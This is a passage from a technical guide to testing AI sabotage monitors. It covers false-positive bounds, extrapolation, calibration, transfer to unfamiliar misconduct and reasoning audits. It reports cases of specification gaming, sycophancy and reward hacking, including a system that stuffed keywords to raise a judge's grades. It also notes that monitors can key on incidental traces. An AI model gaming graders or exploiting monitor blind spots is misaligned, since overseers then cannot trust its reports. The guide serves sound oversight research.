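The second test measures the TPR at the FPR the team intends to use. As a rough guide, false flags outnumber true ones once the FPR exceeds the base rate. *A Naive Bayes Classifier for identifying Class II YSOs* (2023) searches for a type of young star that makes up about one in 1,000 objects, so it treats an FPR of about 0.1% as the critical region. The classifier finds nearly all of these stars at a small FPR but misses about two-thirds of them at an FPR below 0.005%.

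Measuring such low rates takes a lot of benign data. If the true FPR is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent benign trajectories is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a monitor raises no false alarms on 3,000 benign trajectories, its FPR is probably below about 0.1%. At that rate, it could still raise about ten false alarms on the 9,900 benign trajectories in the running example. Each false alarm in the test would raise this upper bound on the FPR.

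| False alarms seen | Upper bound on the FPR from 3,000 trajectories | Trajectories needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 7,800 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 10,500 |

A good monitor can easily fail such a test. One with a true FPR of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trajectories without a false alarm. A team that wants to show the rate is below 0.1% should therefore collect far more than the minimum of 3,000.

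The formula also assumes that the trajectories are independent. Kucukkurt and Elasky's 550 benign trajectories come from 116 tasks. For a monitor that raised no false alarms on them, the upper bound on the FPR would be about 0.5% if every run were independent, but about 2.5% if runs on the same task always got the same verdict, because there would then be only 116 independent tests. The correct bound is somewhere between the two.

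Using the test data to choose a checkpoint makes the bound too optimistic. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have an FPR of 0.1% and make independent errors. The chance that at least one produces no false positives on 3,000 benign trajectories is 64%. Real checkpoints make similar errors, so the chance is lower, but the final measurement still needs fresh data.

### Extrapolating to lower false-positive rates

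A team without enough benign data could measure TPR at higher false-positive rates and extrapolate. One way is to assume that the log-odds of the two rates lie on a straight line:

$$\text{logit}(\text{TPR}) = a + b\,\text{logit}(\text{FPR}), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

The line is exact if the scores in each class, perhaps after stretching the scale, follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell curve with slightly heavy tails. If sabotage scores have mean $\mu_1$ and spread $s_1$, and benign scores have mean $\mu_0$ and spread $s_0$, then at a threshold $t$ the log-odds of the TPR are $(\mu_1-t)/s_1$ and those of the FPR are $(\mu_0-t)/s_0$. Eliminating $t$ gives a line with slope $b = s_0/s_1$.

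This is a reason to try the line, but real scores may not have that shape. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, analyses scores that follow normal distributions. That assumption also gives a straight line, but on a different scale. Suppose a monitor has a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 70% at an FPR of 1%. Both models can fit these two points exactly if the two classes are allowed to have different spreads, but they predict different TPRs at FPRs below 1%.

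| FPR | TPR, logistic scores | TPR, normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (measured) | 70% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 15% | 31% |

Both predictions fail if a few benign trajectories score higher than every attack. For example, if 0.5% of benign trajectories do, the true TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is 0, and measuring TPR at an FPR of 1% or above would not reveal this. This is a realistic worry because accidents and attacks mislabelled as benign are concentrated among the highest-scoring benign trajectories.

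Coarse or all-or-nothing scores can also leave a monitor with no threshold that gives a low but nonzero FPR. If 2% of benign trajectories and 60% of attacks get the top score of 10, no threshold gives an FPR between 0 and 2%. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes the usual practice of joining the measured points with straight lines. Each point on a line corresponds to choosing at random between the thresholds at its two ends, so a team could reach an FPR of 0.1% by reviewing a random one in 20 of the top-scoring trajectories, but the TPR would then be only 3%.

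A developer can test the extrapolation by fitting the line at false-positive rates between 1% and 10%, then comparing its prediction at 0.3% with a direct measurement. Even if the prediction is right, extrapolation is better for deciding how much more data to collect than for certifying a monitor.

### Checking calibration

For the third test, the developer corrects the scores for the base rate, groups held-out trajectories by score, and plots the actual share of sabotage in each group against the average score. A calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. If GRPO has made the monitor overconfident, groups with scores near 0 will contain too much sabotage and groups with scores near 1 too little.

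The plot is more useful than a single calibration error. Suppose the scores for 97% of trajectories are near 0 and off by 0.001, and the scores for the other 3% are off by 0.3. The average error is only about 0.01, even though the scores reviewers see are off by 0.3.

The groups near the threshold need the most data. If 200 trajectories score about 0.05 and ten are sabotage, the observed share matches the score, but the true share could be from about 2.4% to 9%. A team with a threshold of 1/21 couldn't tell from this group whether those trajectories belong above or below it.

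### Testing on unfamiliar sabotage

The fourth test keeps whole types of sabotage and whole environments out of training. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how well training transfers to unfamiliar misconduct, although it used SFT rather than reinforcement learning.

Their benchmark has 1,505 pairs, each with one misbehaving and one benign response to the same or matching requests. It covers three kinds of misconduct: safety violations, such as insecure code; sycophancy, which means giving in to a misleading hint; and specification gaming, which means exploiting a loophole in how the task is judged. To separate sycophancy from ordinary mistakes, the team kept a case only if the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it. For specification gaming, two reviewers had to agree that the model was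 exploiting the loophole.

The team tested 22 models as monitors and reported their miss rates (1 − TPR) and false alarm rates (FPR). Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54).

Asking monitors to quote evidence mostly traded one type of error for the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. Qwen3-14B was an exception and improved on both, with misses falling from 30% to 20% and false alarms from 39% to 36%. All these false alarm rates are far too high for routine use. At 36%, a monitor would flag more than 3,500 of the 9,900 benign trajectories in the running example.

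The team then built a training set of 153,581 examples to test whether familiar, easily produced misconduct could teach a monitor to recognise subtler kinds. After training on insecure code, Qwen3-4B's miss rate on that category fell from 59% to 0%, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. After training on the full dataset, that second rate was 70%. A repeat with Qwen3-8B gave a similar pattern.

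| Qwen3-8B trained on | Insecure code: missed | Insecure code: false alarms | Gaming in code: missed | Gaming in code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 14.8% | 39.5% | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| Insecure code | 0.3% | 2.9% | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| Sycophancy in question answering | 5.6% | 76.3% | 15.2% | 79.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains don't reliably transfer to unseen misconduct, but the false positive rates (FPRs) complicate this conclusion. On specification gaming, the monitor trained on insecure code catches 10.1% of cases at an FPR of 1.0%. The untrained model catches 56.7% at an FPR of 46.6%, which is little better than guessing. If only a random one in 47 of its flags were kept, its FPR would also be 1.0%, but it would catch only 1.2% of cases. So training may have made the monitor more reluctant to flag without making it worse at recognising gaming. The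 comparison is uncertain because the benchmark has only 438 benign examples for specification gaming, so an FPR of 1.0% means at most four false alarms.

The monitors gave only verdicts, so the experiment can't separate a shift in the threshold from a loss of skill. A developer can separate them by testing suspicion scores on unfamiliar sabotage and reporting two sets of metrics. AUROC or TPR at a matched FPR shows whether the monitor can still rank the cases, while TPR and FPR at the threshold chosen in advance show how it would perform in use.

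Testing on new cases can also show whether a monitor depends on memorised data. Li and colleagues tested their model on 31 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions published after the training cut-off of every model in the comparison. The models' relative performance was similar to that on the main test, which is reassuring, though the sample is very small. The team had also removed code comments, because some contained the official identifier of the flaw.

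Testing on held-out environments won't expose a trace that the developer's tools leave in every environment. To check for one, the developer can change the suspected trace while keeping the agent's conduct the same. If renaming the argument "cmd" to "command" lowers the suspicion score, the monitor was relying on the trace. Training a simple classifier on features such as argument names and trajectory length can help find traces to test. If the classifier separates the classes well, a monitor could be using the same features.

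### Reading a sample of the reasoning

The fifth test has people read a random sample of the monitor's reasoning, because a monitor can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The sample should include trajectories the monitor scored correctly, and the readers should check whether the conduct cited in the reasoning occurred and supports the score. They should also compare outputs from early and late in training, because stock phrases are easier to spot across many outputs than in one.

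*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated system that rewrote prompts to raise a judge's grades. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the system began every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them, which raised the grades but added nothing to the explanations. The judge had matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. A developer who rewards reasoning through a grader should compare the grader's judgments with human ones on fresh cases, including outputs from late in training.

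A few reliable labels may prevent the worst exploitation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model graded its own solutions by answering questions about them, and those grades were its reward. After long training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the reasoning became formulaic and detached from the task. Showing the model the correct answers during grading for just 1% of the prompts stabilised training. A monitor's suspicion score already has a label, but its reasoning often doesn't, so a small set of human-checked reasons could stabilise its training in the same way.

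### Measuring what reinforcement learning added

The last test compares the finished monitor with the SFT model it started from and with a well-prompted untrained model, using the same trajectories and the same FPR for all three. Li and colleagues' results for finding security flaws show why both comparisons matter. The second column gives the share of pairs in which a model found the flaw in the vulnerable code and recognised that the repaired code did not have it.

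| Model | Both versions right | Reported the flaw in neither | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 7.5% | 87.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-4B after SFT | 15.0% | 79.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with MARCO | 11.5% | 85.5% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-4B with VULPO | 22.6% | 65.8% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, prompted | 22.5% | 72.0% | 39.6% |

VULPO, the team's method, uses SFT followed by reinforcement learning with rewards for the verdict, the location and the explanation. It gets 15.1 more pairs right per hundred than the prompted model, but SFT alone accounts for about half of that gain. MARCO, an earlier method that mainly rewards correct verdicts, did worse than SFT, although the team had to reproduce it without the original model. A much larger model with only a prompt did about as well as VULPO, so the case for training depends partly on the cost of running the larger model.

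The language model that graded these results had also graded VULPO's outputs during training. When the team used a different grader for the final test, the share of pairs VULPO got right fell only from 22.6% to 22.3%. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from quirks of one grader, though two language models can make the same mistakes.

Before crediting a gain to reinforcement learning, a developer should train the SFT model on the same additional data and repeat both runs with several random seeds. Otherwise, the gain may come from the extra data or from chance.
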